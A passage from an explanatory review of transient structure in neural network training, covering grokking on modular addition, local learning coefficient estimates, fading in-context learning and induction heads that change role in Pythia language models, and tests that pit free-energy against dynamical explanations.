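| 18 | 0.712 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.4 |

One frequency barely separates 17 from 25, but the other four distinguish them. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five frequencies from the network, its performance fell to chance. Removing every frequency except those five improved performance slightly.

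Some networks trained on this task combine the angles differently. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* argues that they still share one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. "The general solution" may therefore cover many quite different weight settings.

### The memorised answers go last

Knowing the five frequencies allowed Nanda and colleagues to measure the two solutions separately at earlier checkpoints. They calculated a *restricted loss*, with every other frequency removed, to see how well the general circuit worked alone. For the *excluded loss* they removed the five key frequencies instead, which shows how well the network manages without that circuit. Both measures changed gradually while test accuracy was still low, and they divide training into three phases:

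1. **Memorisation.** The network fits the training sums without a general rule.
2. **Circuit formation.** The trigonometric circuit grows, although the memorised answers are still there.
3. **Cleanup.** Weight decay removes the memorised components.

Test accuracy rises suddenly during cleanup, when the general circuit is already in place, so the jump is a poor guide to when the network learned the rule. The memorised solution also dissolves in a stronger sense than the false beliefs of the deep linear network, because its components shrink, whereas in the linear network a later component cancelled an earlier one that remained at full strength.

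*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive these measures from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. This limits their practical use, because nobody could have calculated the restricted loss at step 5,000 without already knowing which frequencies the network would end up using.

Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation. They also cite Thilak and colleagues, who argue that grokking can occur without explicit regularisation, through an instability in the optimiser that may itself act as a regulariser. Some pressure on the weights therefore seems to matter, but it need not come from weight decay.

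### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain this pressure by the size of the weights each circuit needs. A network that already answers every training example correctly can still lower its loss by giving more confident answers. This requires larger output scores and therefore larger weights, which weight decay penalises. They call a circuit more *efficient* if it produces the same scores from smaller weights. If the general circuit is more efficient, gradient descent can lower the total loss by strengthening it and weakening the memorised answers.

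Efficiency explains why the general circuit eventually replaces memorisation, but not why memorisation comes first. Varma and colleagues explain the order by adding that the general circuit must be slower to learn. They tested the two explanations together in a simulation with two fixed lookup tables, one correct on every input and the other correct only on the training inputs. Gradient descent adjusts the strength of each table. Each strength is a product of two numbers, as in a two-layer linear network, so a table's strength grows more slowly if it starts smaller.

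The simulation reproduced grokking when the general table was more efficient but slower than the memorising one. The general table began to grow noticeably only around step 2,500, then took over from the memorising table, and the total size of the weights fell. The general table never grew when Varma and colleagues made it less efficient. When they made both tables equally fast, test loss fell along with training loss, without a delay. They set the efficiencies and speeds by hand, so the simulation shows only that these differences are enough to produce grokking.

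Measurements on trained networks agree with the efficiency argument. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) reports 20 runs, 14 of which had a clear gap between memorising and generalising. In all 14, the weight norm fell steadily from memorisation to generalisation. The paper conjectures that the switch happens when the norm has fallen to 30–50% of its value at memorisation. But weight decay shrinks unneeded weights whatever the reason for grokking, so Varma and colleagues' predictions about dataset size are a harder test of the argument.

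### Reversing the change with less data

The general circuit needs no extra weight to handle another training example, while a memorising circuit has to store each one. Memorising should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, but below some critical size it should be more efficient than the general circuit.

Suppose the general circuit needs a squared norm of 400 to give confident answers, and memorising needs 0.2 for each training sum. The two norms are equal at 2,000 sums, which is the critical size. Weight decay favours the general circuit at 3,830 sums, where memorising needs 766, and favours memorising at 1,000 sums, where it needs only 200. Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both, so the critical size stays the same.

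Varma and colleagues predicted two new effects from this argument and found both. They call the first *ungrokking*. When they continued training a network that had already grokked, but on a dataset well below the critical size, its test accuracy fell from perfect to low. The second, *semi-grokking*, occurs near the critical size, where the two circuits are about equally efficient. One network improved late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but its test accuracy reached only 83%.

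Ungrokking resembles ordinary forgetting, in which training on new data damages an old skill. But Varma and colleagues' theory predicts more specifically that the loss occurs even if researchers only remove examples, that it sets in sharply around the critical size, and that its extent doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay. The general circuit still answers every remaining example correctly, so errors on the training set don't cause its loss. Fading in-context learning is puzzling for the same reason but, unlike ungrokking, it happens without any change to the data.

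### Why the free energy formula predicts no memorising stage

The loss–complexity account has trouble explaining why grokking starts with memorisation. The memorised and general solutions both fit the training data almost perfectly, so their loss terms in the free energy formula nearly cancel. If the general solution also has the lower local learning coefficient (LLC), it has the lower free energy at every sample size. Treating training steps as samples, as Carroll and colleagues did for regression, doesn't help, because the memorised solution isn't preferable at any number of steps. Adding the weight-decay penalty to the loss favours the general solution even more.

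In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, Panickssery and Vaintrob (2023) compared networks that had learned addition modulo $p$ with networks trained on random operations, which have no rule to find. The estimated LLC was about $8p$ for the networks that had learned addition. For memorising networks with $p$ up to 25, it was close to the number of stored examples, $0.8p^2$, apart from a constant offset. Ignoring the offset, the LLC at $p = 23$ is about 184 for the general solution and 423 for memorising. With 423 training examples, the LLC terms favour the general solution by roughly 1,400, so memorising would be favoured overall only if the lower-order terms outweighed that difference.

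Carroll and colleagues appeal to these lower-order terms to explain grokking within the Bayesian theory, but they don't calculate them and note that they are less well understood than the LLC. In the six-input autoencoder, the constant that moved the predicted switch was only 2.75. A network with thousands of parameters could have much larger lower-order terms, but they would also have to favour the memorising solution. A prior that prefers small weights favours the general solution instead, because its weights are smaller.

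The same estimates do suggest that Bayesian selection plays a role when the amount of data varies. If memorising adds about one to the LLC per example while the general solution stays at $8p$, memorising is the simpler solution for fewer than about $8p$ examples. This threshold resembles Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size. At the same rates, it would be about 900 sums for $p = 113$, although the rates depend on the architecture. Nanda and colleagues trained on more than four times as many sums and still saw a long memorising stage, so the threshold can't explain the delay.

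### Learning speed and the delay

Differences in learning speed explain the delay more directly. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* draws on an analysis by Tian (2025) of why the general circuit is slow to form in a two-layer network. The output layer can quickly fit the training labels by combining the hidden layer's random initial features. At this stage, the gradients reaching the hidden layer are mostly noise. The hidden layer learns useful features only later, once those gradients carry a clear signal about the task.

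The paper therefore uses the LLC to indicate which solution is statistically preferred, and the dynamics of training to explain when the network moves to it. Unlike Carroll and colleagues, the paper's authors explicitly decline to treat training time as a sample size.

Experiments with the learning rate support the dynamical half of this explanation. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) used the same architecture as Varma and colleagues and found that the effective learning rate, roughly the step size relative to the size of the weights, was critical to grokking. Raising it again could trigger grokking at any point in training, and the rates that triggered it also made the network's features change faster.

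The view of gradient descent as a sampler could also explain this result, since it too predicts that higher learning rates favour solutions with a lower LLC. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* reports that higher rates shorten the memorising stage and lower the peak of the LLC, and it interprets both effects in this way. But Nanda and colleagues' network grokked even though every step used the full training set, so the switch does not require noise from random batches.

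Free energy has also been a weak predictor of the timing of transitions. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained 500 networks on addition modulo 53, of which 168 grokked. He tested whether the change in free energy between memorising and generalising predicted the time between them. The two were related in the expected direction, but a linear fit explained little of the variation. In small autoencoders, the direction of the relationship depended on how he detected the transitions. His hypothesis came from chemistry, where the rate of a reaction depends on the barrier between two states and not only on their difference in energy, so he suggests estimating such barriers next.

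### What happens to the LLC during grokking

*A Basin-Selection Perspective* has the clearest measurements. Averaged over 100 runs with $p = 53$, the estimated LLC rose to a peak and then fell while training accuracy stayed the same and validation accuracy climbed. The average curvature of the loss peaked and fell at about the same time. After both accuracies levelled off, the curvature began to rise again, but the LLC kept falling. If these estimates are right, the network becomes simpler as it generalises, which contradicts the version of "simple before complex" in which complexity never decreases.

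For a network with $K$ hidden units, the paper's exact formulas give the memorising solution an LLC of at most $pK/2$ and a generic late solution an LLC of $K(3p-1)/2$. With $K = 1{,}024$ and $p = 53$, those values are about 27,000 and 81,000, so the late solution looks more complex. The order would reverse only if the trained network used fewer than about 343 distinct hidden units. The comparison is also uneven, because the memorising formula holds the first layer fixed and counts only the output weights. The case for a fall in complexity therefore depends on the sampled estimates.

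Those estimates vary between studies. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) also trained on 40% of the sums modulo 53, but with a smaller network of a different design. The network's LLC rose early and then declined smoothly, even when the network generalised, although a count of its internal features dropped sharply at that point.

Some of the disagreement may come from two sampler settings, the weight $n\beta$ on the loss and the strength $\gamma$ of the pull towards the checkpoint. Along a direction $w$ where the loss rises as $w^2/2$, the true contribution to the LLC is 0.5, but the estimate is

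$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta}{n\beta+\gamma}$$

Both papers set $\gamma = 5$. *A Basin-Selection Perspective* used $n\beta = 30$, which gives 0.43, while *Superposition as Lossy Compression* used $n\beta = 2$, which gives 0.14. The usual choice of $\beta = 1/\log n$ would make $n\beta$ about 160 for this dataset and give 0.48. At $n\beta = 2$, the pull towards the checkpoint hides much of the loss surface. The networks also differ, so we can't tell how much of the contrast this explains.

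Panickssery and Vaintrob adjusted the sampler's temperature and let the sampler move only at right angles to the gradient, to stop it from drifting towards lower loss at checkpoints in the middle of training. Their estimates, which used only training data, then followed the test loss. They warn that such estimates are sensitive to the settings and can't be checked against an exact theoretical value. A reader of their post objected that the curve doesn't show where generalisation begins and may simply reflect the falling training loss.

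The two groups also found different effects of width. Panickssery and Vaintrob found that larger networks had only slightly higher LLCs after training. In the later paper, the final LLC grew in proportion to the number of hidden units, even though all the networks generalised. Memorising networks also don't always have higher LLCs than generalising ones. In a side experiment on sine waves, Lakkapragada estimated a lower LLC for a wide memorising network than for a compact generalising one, though the two had different architectures.

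*Less is More* (2025) gives some independent support, using a measure that doesn't use the loss surface. It tracked the local dimension of a language model's internal representations, meaning the number of directions in which nearby representations vary. On modular addition, this dimension rose and then dropped in the runs that grokked. In two runs that had only 10% and 15% of the data and didn't grok, it rose and then stayed mostly flat.

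### Sorting lists with two attention heads

The LLC can also fall without a change from memorising to generalising, as it does in small attention-only transformers that learn to sort lists of numbers from 0 to 50. With two heads, the estimated LLC peaks at around step 1,000 and then starts to fall. At the peak, each head handles nearly the whole range of numbers. As the LLC falls, the heads divide the numbers between them, so that each copies only certain ranges to the output. A natural reading is that two specialised heads make a simpler solution than two overlapping ones.

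Variations on the experiment complicate this reading. A model with a single head can't divide labour between heads, yet its LLC also falls, though by less, while accuracy stays at 100%. Noise in the training data prevents both the fall and the division of labour. Without weight decay, the heads specialise less clearly but the LLC still falls, so weight decay can't be the only cause of simplification.

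In a model with three heads, the third handles a small range of numbers when the LLC peaks. As the LLC falls, the second head takes over that range, and the third ends up producing roughly the negative of the other two heads' combined output. The third head is still active, so a transient structure can end up in a new role even while the network as a whole becomes simpler.

### When the general solution is the one that fades

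Training on modular arithmetic doesn't always end with the general rule. Carroll and colleagues list *Learning to grok* (2024) by He, Doshi and colleagues among the studies in which a general solution gives way to a memorising one. The transformers in that study do modular arithmetic in context, using examples in the input, which makes the setting closer to the regression and image tasks than to ordinary grokking. The direction of the change therefore depends on how the task is posed and which solutions the data favour, as well as on the arithmetic.

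## Transient structure in language models trained on text

On synthetic tasks, researchers decide which strategies can work and build probes to tell them apart. They do not have this control with ordinary text, so the evidence of transience in language models is patchier. Much of it comes from Pythia, a family of open models trained for 143,000 steps, whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. The clearest case of a lost ability involves words that a model has never seen.

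### Guessing the role of an unknown word

Someone who reads "the gluck is wug" can tell that "gluck" is a noun and "wug" an adjective. *Dual Process Learning* (Anand, Lepori et al., 2024) tested whether language models can do the same. The test replaced a token's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, with random numbers, so the model could learn about the token only from its context. The paper calls success on this test structural in-context learning, to distinguish it from ordinary in-context learning (ICL) with familiar tokens.

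They mainly studied the MultiBERTs, retrained copies of BERT, a transformer that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. At each checkpoint of three training runs, they trained a linear classifier to tell nouns from adjectives, using the model's internal activity on ordinary sentences. They then applied the classifier to sentences of the form "The [noun] is [adjective]".

| Words in the two slots | Result over training |
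|---|---|
| random vectors | accuracy rises early, then falls to chance |
| swapped, as in "The happy is dog" | the classification depends less on position and more on the word |
| ordinary, as in "The dog is happy" | layer 7 loses nearly all its advantage over the embeddings |

The results come from layer 7, where the classifier worked best on ordinary sentences. The middle layers showed the early peak most strongly, while the very early and very late layers stayed near chance throughout training. The ability to handle random vectors disappeared after fairly few steps, but the shift away from context on familiar words took much longer. That shift was faster for common words than for rare ones. Anand and colleagues attribute this difference to common words receiving more updates.

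The last row of the table is the weakest evidence of a loss. The embeddings contain no context, so layer 7's advantage over them would also shrink if they came to store each word's usual class. The random-vector result has a related problem. The classifier is trained on familiar words, so once the embeddings store word classes, it can rely on those and fail on random vectors even if the model still computes the vectors' roles from context.

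A second test uses the model's own output instead of a classifier. Anand and colleagues gave the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model syllogisms of the form "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and compared the probabilities it assigned to Z, the correct completion, and Y. They tested a checkpoint every 5,000 training steps. When all three terms were letters of the alphabet, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. When X was an unseen token, accuracy rose early and then fell below chance.

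A score below chance means that the model prefers the wrong answer, Y. An induction head would also choose Y, because Y followed X in the first premise. The later model may therefore still use the context, but copy from it instead of combining the premises.

### Resetting the embeddings

In a small synthetic version of the BERT task, the ability disappeared at the same time as word classes became readable from the embeddings. By the end of training, the embeddings of nouns and adjectives had formed separate clusters, far from the random vectors, so an unseen token no longer resembled any input the later layers normally receive.

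As a remedy, Anand and colleagues propose keeping the embeddings from settling. They use active forgetting, a technique that other researchers had developed to help models learn new languages, which resets every token embedding at regular intervals during training. Information stored in the embeddings never lasts long, so the rest of the network has to work with vectors that are close to random.

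They tested this on a six-layer model with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, resetting the embeddings every 1,000 steps. Accuracy on unseen tokens became nearly perfect for every distribution of word frequencies they tried, but the model stopped memorising word classes. They therefore introduced temporary forgetting, in which the resets stop after a set number of steps. With suitable settings, the model memorised common words and still used context for rare and unseen ones. If the resets stopped too early, the model only sometimes kept its ability to handle unseen tokens.

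Raising weight decay from 0.01 to 0.1 had little or no effect, although Singh and colleagues had found that a penalty on large weights could preserve ICL on images. The difference is understandable, since shrinking the weights doesn't train the later layers on random embeddings.

A variant of the method also worked on the pretrained language model GPT-2 large. During 2,000 steps of fine-tuning on Wikipedia text, Anand and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens with random vectors and restored the original embeddings after each step. Accuracy on syllogisms with an unseen token rose from 0.02 to 0.927, while accuracy with familiar tokens barely changed, from 0.933 to 0.923. Ordinary fine-tuning left accuracy on unseen tokens well below chance. The effect is large, but it was measured on a single simple task, and it is still unknown whether resets would help during large-scale pretraining.

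### From word pairs to induction heads

Hoogland and colleagues, whose regression transformer became simpler late in training, also trained a small language model on part of the Pile, a large collection of English text. The model has two attention-only layers and about 3 million parameters. They divided the 50,000 training steps into stages at the plateaus of the estimated local learning coefficient (LLC), then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and attention patterns.

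| Training steps | Change in loss | Change in estimated LLC | What they observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | −2.33 | +26.4 | predictions approach bigram frequencies |
| 900–6,500 | −1.22 | +22.5 | better prediction of common three- and four-token sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | −0.18 | −1.57 | previous-token heads form |
| 8,500–17,000 | −0.40 | +8.62 | induction heads form and ICL improves |
| 17,000–50,000 | −0.34 | +1.77 | no significant change found |

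Here, a bigram predictor uses only the current token and how often other tokens follow it in the training text. After "United", for example, it might predict "States". The bigram strategy on Markov chains instead counts transitions within the input. The model's predictions were closest to the bigram frequencies at around step 900, then moved away from them.

Bigram prediction is transient in this limited sense. But any better predictor must depart from bigram frequencies whenever earlier words help predict the next one, so the measure can't show whether the model still uses the word pairs it memorised. The order of the stages is more informative. This model memorised word pairs before it acquired ICL, whereas the image networks acquired ICL before they relied on memorised labels.

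The LLC results mostly match what the loss–complexity account predicts. About 85% of the net rise in the LLC came in the first two stages, along with most of the fall in loss. The exception is the stage when the previous-token heads formed, in which both the LLC and the loss fell. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that interaction between heads may be responsible, but they haven't tested this.

The drop of 1.57 is small, and the estimates were stable only when the sampler was pulled strongly enough towards the checkpoint, which can keep it from exploring part of the loss surface. Runs with other random seeds went through similar stages. If the drop is real, the network's complexity fell slightly just as a recognisable structure was forming, which contradicts the version of "simple before complex" in which complexity never decreases.

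The induction circuit also began to form earlier than the attention patterns suggest. The heads that would later form it began to read from and write to a shared part of the residual stream during the second stage, before their attention patterns changed. A plateau in the LLC is therefore a convenient boundary, but structures don't necessarily begin to form there.

### Induction heads that take on another role

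An induction head can continue a repeated sequence, but many tasks require more than copying. Given "hot: cold, big: small, fast:", a model should answer "slow", which isn't in the prompt. Some attention heads help by producing a function vector, a compressed representation of the task (here, "give the opposite"). Adding this vector to the model's activations can make it perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

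Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, measured an induction score and a function-vector score for attention heads. The induction score is the share of a head's attention that goes to the correct earlier token when a random sequence repeats. To compute the function-vector score, they averaged the head's output over normal prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

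Yin and Steinhardt tracked the induction and function-vector scores of attention heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Strong induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 and strong function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Early in training, many of the heads that later became function-vector heads had induction scores as high as those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then declined as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the opposite direction.

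It is unclear whether these heads lose their earlier function or only add another. Yin and Steinhardt offer two conjectures:

- **Replacement.** Induction is an early, simpler version of the function-vector mechanism, and a head abandons it once the better mechanism works.
- **Combination.** The head performs both functions, and its induction score falls because it divides its attention between them.

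They favour replacement because removing function-vector heads that have low induction scores still greatly reduces accuracy, which is hard to explain if the mechanism depends on induction. But the removed heads may not be the ones that changed. At the end of training, function-vector heads in most of the models still had higher induction scores than roughly 90–95% of all heads, which suggests some of the earlier behaviour remains. Most heads have very low scores, though, so this ranking is a poor measure of how much induction a head still performs.

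A better test would disable the converted heads at an early and a late checkpoint and compare how much the model's predictions on repeated sequences worsen. If they worsened only at the early checkpoint, the heads would have stopped contributing to induction, like the previous-token heads that changed function in the small image transformer. The model as a whole doesn't lose induction either way, because the scores of its dedicated induction heads level off or decline only slightly.

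These results also complicate the claim by Olsson and colleagues that induction heads play a major role in ICL in large models. Yin and Steinhardt disabled the leading induction heads while keeping the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples no more than disabling random heads did. But in models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage on the measure Olsson and colleagues use, which is the improvement in prediction between the 50th and 500th tokens. The disappearance of an induction head could therefore clearly affect one measure of ICL while barely changing the other.

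### Tracking features across checkpoints

Features are often easier to track than whole behaviours. A feature here is a direction in the model's internal activity that responds to something recognisable, such as plural nouns. Most studies of features during pretraining focus on when they appear. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders, which break activity down into features, to find when particular concepts emerge. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training and that more complex ones emerge later.

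*Crosscoding Through Time* also examines features that fade. It fits crosscoders with 16,384 features to the middle layers of Pythia, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models with about a billion parameters each. Each crosscoder covers three checkpoints, which for Pythia come after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training.

The paper estimates how much removing a feature would affect the model's choice of a verb that agrees with its subject, then divides the effect at each checkpoint by the total across all three. A detector for the word fragment "-ists" scores 0.45, 0.41 and 0.14, so it becomes less important, while a detector for prepositions scores 0.00, 0.01 and 0.99. In general, detectors for particular fragments give way to detectors for grammatical categories. The method ranks the features most important to agreement, so it doesn't measure what share of all features vanish.

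Two checkpoints are not enough to tell whether a feature has disappeared for good. A detector for the fragment "man" has importance scores of 0.52, 0.01 and 0.46 at three successive checkpoints, so comparing only the first two would miss its return. In BLOOM, a feature may fade because a broader one replaces it. Early in training the model has many detectors for individual languages, and later more of its important features respond to several languages at once.

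In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) studied the readout, the matrix that turns the model's final hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Each token has a row in this matrix, and they fitted one dictionary of features to every row at 32 checkpoints. In Pythia-1B, 24% of the features peaked early and then decayed.

That figure depends heavily on the first few checkpoints. When they fitted another dictionary to Pythia-1B using only checkpoints from step 256 onwards, the share fell to 0.02%. Step 256 comes less than 0.2% of the way through training. The decaying features may have represented something the model used very briefly. He and colleagues suggest an early stage in which it predicts from word frequencies alone. Alternatively, many of these features may only describe the random starting weights, which the dictionary has to reconstruct if the earliest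 checkpoints are included.

The share of features that language models lose during training also varies between models and with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. Nearly all the features persisted in Pythia-6.9B, while most of those in OLMo-2-7B emerged late.

### Vanished features and failures of tracking

A feature can seem to vanish because the method failed to track it. If researchers fit a separate dictionary to each checkpoint, they have to match the features afterwards, and even dictionaries fitted to the same data with different random seeds contain partly different features. A shared dictionary avoids the matching step by giving each feature the same label at every checkpoint.

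In He and colleagues' dictionary, feature $f$ is active for token $v$ at checkpoint $t$ if

$$z_{v,f}\,\lVert D_f^{(t)}\rVert > \theta_f$$

The code $z_{v,f}$ is the strength of the feature for that token and stays the same throughout training. The direction $D_f^{(t)}$ can change at every checkpoint, and its length $\lVert D_f^{(t)}\rVert$ shows how strongly the model expresses the feature. If a token's code is 3 and the threshold $\theta_f$ is 1, the feature is active at a length of 0.5, where the product of code and length is 1.5, but not at a length of 0.2, where the product is 0.6. A feature that only rotates keeps its length, so rotation alone doesn't count as disappearance.

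A fixed set of codes can't describe a feature that first groups one set of words and later a quite different set. The dictionary would need two features, one that vanishes and one that appears, even if the model had gradually changed a single structure.

The studies suggest several checks:

- **Reconstruction.** The dictionary should describe every checkpoint well. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, replacing the model's activity with the crosscoder's version usually raised the loss by less than 0.2. He and colleagues' dictionaries explained 81–92% of the variation in the readout.
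- **Refitting.** A real disappearance should survive a change in dictionary size or choice of checkpoints. The 24% figure fails this check. The timing of the readout's main reorganisation passes it, because 20 of 21 Pythia dictionaries placed it between steps 512 and about 1,600 and the other chose the adjacent period.
- **Effects on the model.** Removing a vanished feature should matter at the early checkpoint and not at the late one. The gradient-based estimates in *Crosscoding Through Time* only approximate this test.

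A change in behaviour is no safer as a guide to what the model has stored, since the readout itself changes during training. The score for token $v$ is the product $h\cdot w_v$ of the hidden state $h$ and the token's row $w_v$. If these become $h'$ and $w_v'$ at a later checkpoint, the score changes by

$$(h'-h)\cdot w_v + h'\cdot(w_v'-w_v)$$

The score can fall even if the hidden state stays the same. He and colleagues found a similar gap between hidden states and output early in training. By step 512, a linear classifier could tell from the hidden states of Pythia-6.9B whether a subject was singular or plural almost every time, yet the model still chose between "is" and "are" at chance. They studied abilities that had not yet appeared in the output rather than ones that had faded from it, but the same comparison could show whether the hidden states of later Pythia-1.4B checkpoints still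 contain the information needed for the unseen-token syllogisms.

### Why in-context learning seems to persist

None of these studies shows general ICL fading in a large language model. In all seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt followed, accuracy on tasks with worked examples kept rising until the end of training. Pythia-1.4B lost its ability to complete syllogisms only for unseen tokens. The losses in language models are narrower than the loss of ICL on images. These models lose a particular ability with unfamiliar input, the earlier role of some heads, or a feature that mattered for a time.

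One likely reason is that text contains many rare words and names, which a model has few chances to memorise. In Anand and colleagues' synthetic task, as in the image experiments, uneven frequencies let a network memorise common items and use context for rare ones. But when the distribution was very uneven (a power-law exponent of 1.5), the model eventually failed on rare words altogether, because it had not learned their embeddings and could no longer handle unfamiliar ones.

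Ambiguous words also give context a lasting advantage over memorisation. "Green" is usually an adjective but can be a noun, so a model that stores one class per word will sometimes be wrong. If a share $\varepsilon$ of words are equally likely to belong to either class, such a model can be right at most $1-\varepsilon/2$ of the time, or 95% when $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, while a model that uses context can be right every time. Anand and colleagues' model mostly memorised the unambiguous words when 1% of words were ambiguous, but when 50% were, it used context even for words whose class never varied.

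Weight decay is another possible reason, since it prolonged ICL on images, but none of these studies varied it while pretraining a language model. They also did not test whether training on each document only once preserves ICL. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (Wang, Tang and Qi, 2026) describes Pythia's pretraining as one-pass. A single pass gives a model little chance to memorise whole documents, but common words and facts still recur across documents. In the image networks, recurring characters were enough for ICL to fade.

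The models may also have trained too briefly to show a decline, since the fading in fully bursty image runs appeared only when Singh and colleagues extended the training.

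## How the two explanations fare across the cases

The table sets the eight cases side by side. "Not measured" means that the studies of that case did not measure the quantity.

| Case | Forms first | Replaces it | Loss | Complexity | What dissolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-input autoencoder | square | pentagon | falls | rises (LLC) | exact copies of four inputs; their arrows stay in use |
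| Deep linear network | false property | correct prediction | falls | rises (rank) | output only |
| Diagonal linear network | substitute feature | better features | falls | rises or falls (active coordinates) | the mechanism itself |
| Image transformers | ICL | CIWL | falls | not measured | output; in the two-layer network, first-layer heads change role and the second layer survives |
| Regression transformers | ridge | dMMSE | falls | unclear (LLC during training); not measured for the ridge stage itself | output; circuit not measured |
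| Markov chain transformers | bigram inference | bigram retrieval | falls | not measured | output and the matching step; previous-token attention seems to survive |
| Modular addition | memorised answers | trigonometric rule | already near zero | falls in most estimates (LLC) | the mechanism itself |
| Language models, unseen words | use of context | stored word classes | not measured alongside the probe | not measured | output; circuit not measured |

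Researchers have estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) in only three of these cases, and not in the image transformers, where transience is best known.

### What both explanations predict

Both explanations predict that the loss keeps falling while a structure disappears, that training slows down near critical points, and that a network memorises its tasks later when there are more of them. None of these observations can therefore distinguish between the two explanations.

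Linear networks don't settle which explanation is right either, although they are the best understood mathematically. They show that gradient descent can produce transience without noise or a posterior, but not that it works this way in a transformer. Carroll and colleagues cite deep linear networks as an example of the progression they want to explain, from simple solutions with high loss to complex ones with low loss, and note that each such model has its own notion of complexity. In the diagonal network, rescaling the features can put the more complex solution first, but "complex" there means having more active coordinates. The LLC is undefined at the saddles where the network pauses, so this example can't refute the loss–complexity account.

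The two explanations may also overlap. Carroll and colleagues propose an unknown principle of "dynamic" selection, taking the word from nonlinear dynamics, where flat directions around a critical point are known to influence nearby paths. If the LLC affects training in this way, the loss–complexity account would summarize the dynamics rather than offer an alternative explanation.

The last column of the table distinguishes the two explanations slightly. The free energy formula compares whole regions of parameter space and does not predict which parts of a circuit survive. A dynamical account based on shared parts predicts that reusable parts will stay, as they did in the two-layer image transformer.

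### Removing the final solution from the data

In the free energy formula, the point at which a network should move from guessing to ICL depends only on the losses and LLCs of those two solutions, so changing the training data to rule out the later strategy shouldn't delay the move. The dynamical account predicts a delay if ICL and the later strategy help to build a part that both use.

Singh and colleagues found that ICL appeared early when CIWL was also possible, and very slowly when it wasn't. This is the clearest result in favour of the dynamical account.

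The loss–complexity account can explain the delay only if ICL has a lower LLC on the standard data than on data where the labels change every time. This is possible because the LLC depends on the data as well as the network. On the standard data, a network that uses ICL can also store some correct associations without increasing its loss, but when the labels change every time, any stored association produces errors. ICL may therefore have more flat directions, and so a lower LLC, on the standard data. Estimating the LLC of an ICL network on both kinds of data would show whether it does.

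The Markov chain experiments removed the early strategy instead of the late one, and the bigram strategy then formed sooner. Both accounts expect that.

### Starting from the final solution

The free energy formula has no term for the network's initial weights. If steps count as samples from the moment training begins, the formula predicts that a network started at the final solution will first move to the simpler one and later return. But nothing in gradient descent would drive the network from one solution to another with a higher loss.

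When Singh and colleagues continued training from networks in which CIWL had fully formed, ICL never appeared, but it appeared briefly when CIWL was only partly formed. They call this influence of a later strategy on an earlier one "backwards hysteresis".

A defender of the loss–complexity account could reasonably reply that the sample count should include the earlier training, or that a barrier separates the two solutions. But the first reply makes the prediction depend on how one chooses to count samples, and the second explains the result by dynamics. The test also assumes that ICL has the lower LLC, which is one of the gaps in the table.

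In ungrokking, a network returned to its earlier solution, but only after researchers shrank the dataset. The LLC estimates and the argument from weight norms both predict this, so the result is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

### Transience that stops when there are many tasks

If the formula is right, networks above the task diversity threshold stay at ridge only because training ended too soon. Networks just below the threshold should then begin to leave ridge near the end of training.

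Carroll and colleagues point out that, around the threshold, error on new tasks reaches its lowest point well before the end of training. With 256 tasks, it did so at step 29,700 of 150,000. As the number of tasks grows, the switch still happens in the first fifth of training, but less and less completely until it stops happening at all, rather than moving later until it falls past the end of the run.

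The dynamical account doesn't automatically do better. Since dMMSE has the lower loss, gradient descent should also reach it eventually unless something prevents it. If the obstacle is that the network can't implement dMMSE accurately enough to benefit from it, the two accounts agree, because no available solution has a lower loss than ridge.

The Markov chain results allow a sharper test of this possibility. As the number of chains, $M$, approaches a fixed value, $M^*$, the lifetime of bigram inference appears to grow roughly as $(M^*-M)^{-2}$, becoming infinite at $M^*$. In the free energy formula, the switching time becomes infinite only if the loss gap shrinks to zero. If the difference in LLC is constant, the gap would have to shrink roughly as the square of the distance from $M^*$. Researchers could check this by measuring the loss of the best memorising network near $M^*$.

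### Whether complexity can fall

In its simplified form, the loss–complexity account allows only moves that raise the LLC. Gradient descent can also make moves that lower it, and the diagonal network shows one move of each kind.

Estimated LLCs have fallen during grokking, late in regression training, and slightly while previous-token heads formed in a small language model. One explanation is that noise in training pulls the network towards the more degenerate of the solutions with equal loss, so the LLC could drift down once the training loss is close to zero. This fits the second half of grokking but does not explain the first half, in which the network memorises.

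If the estimates are reliable, the falls count against the simplified formula more than they count for any particular dynamical theory.

### Whether the timing rule holds

The strictest test is whether, at the switch, $n/\log n$ equals the difference in LLC divided by the difference in loss. Carroll and colleagues list the step at which each network came closest to ridge but do not fit this rule to those steps.

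As a rough check, if one step counts as one sample, $n/\log n$ at the closest approach is 394 for 32 tasks, 407 for 46, 1,008 for 64 and 1,532 for 128, an almost fourfold increase. The estimated LLC of dMMSE stops rising at 32 tasks, so the loss gap would have to shrink to about a quarter of its size over this range to account for the increase.

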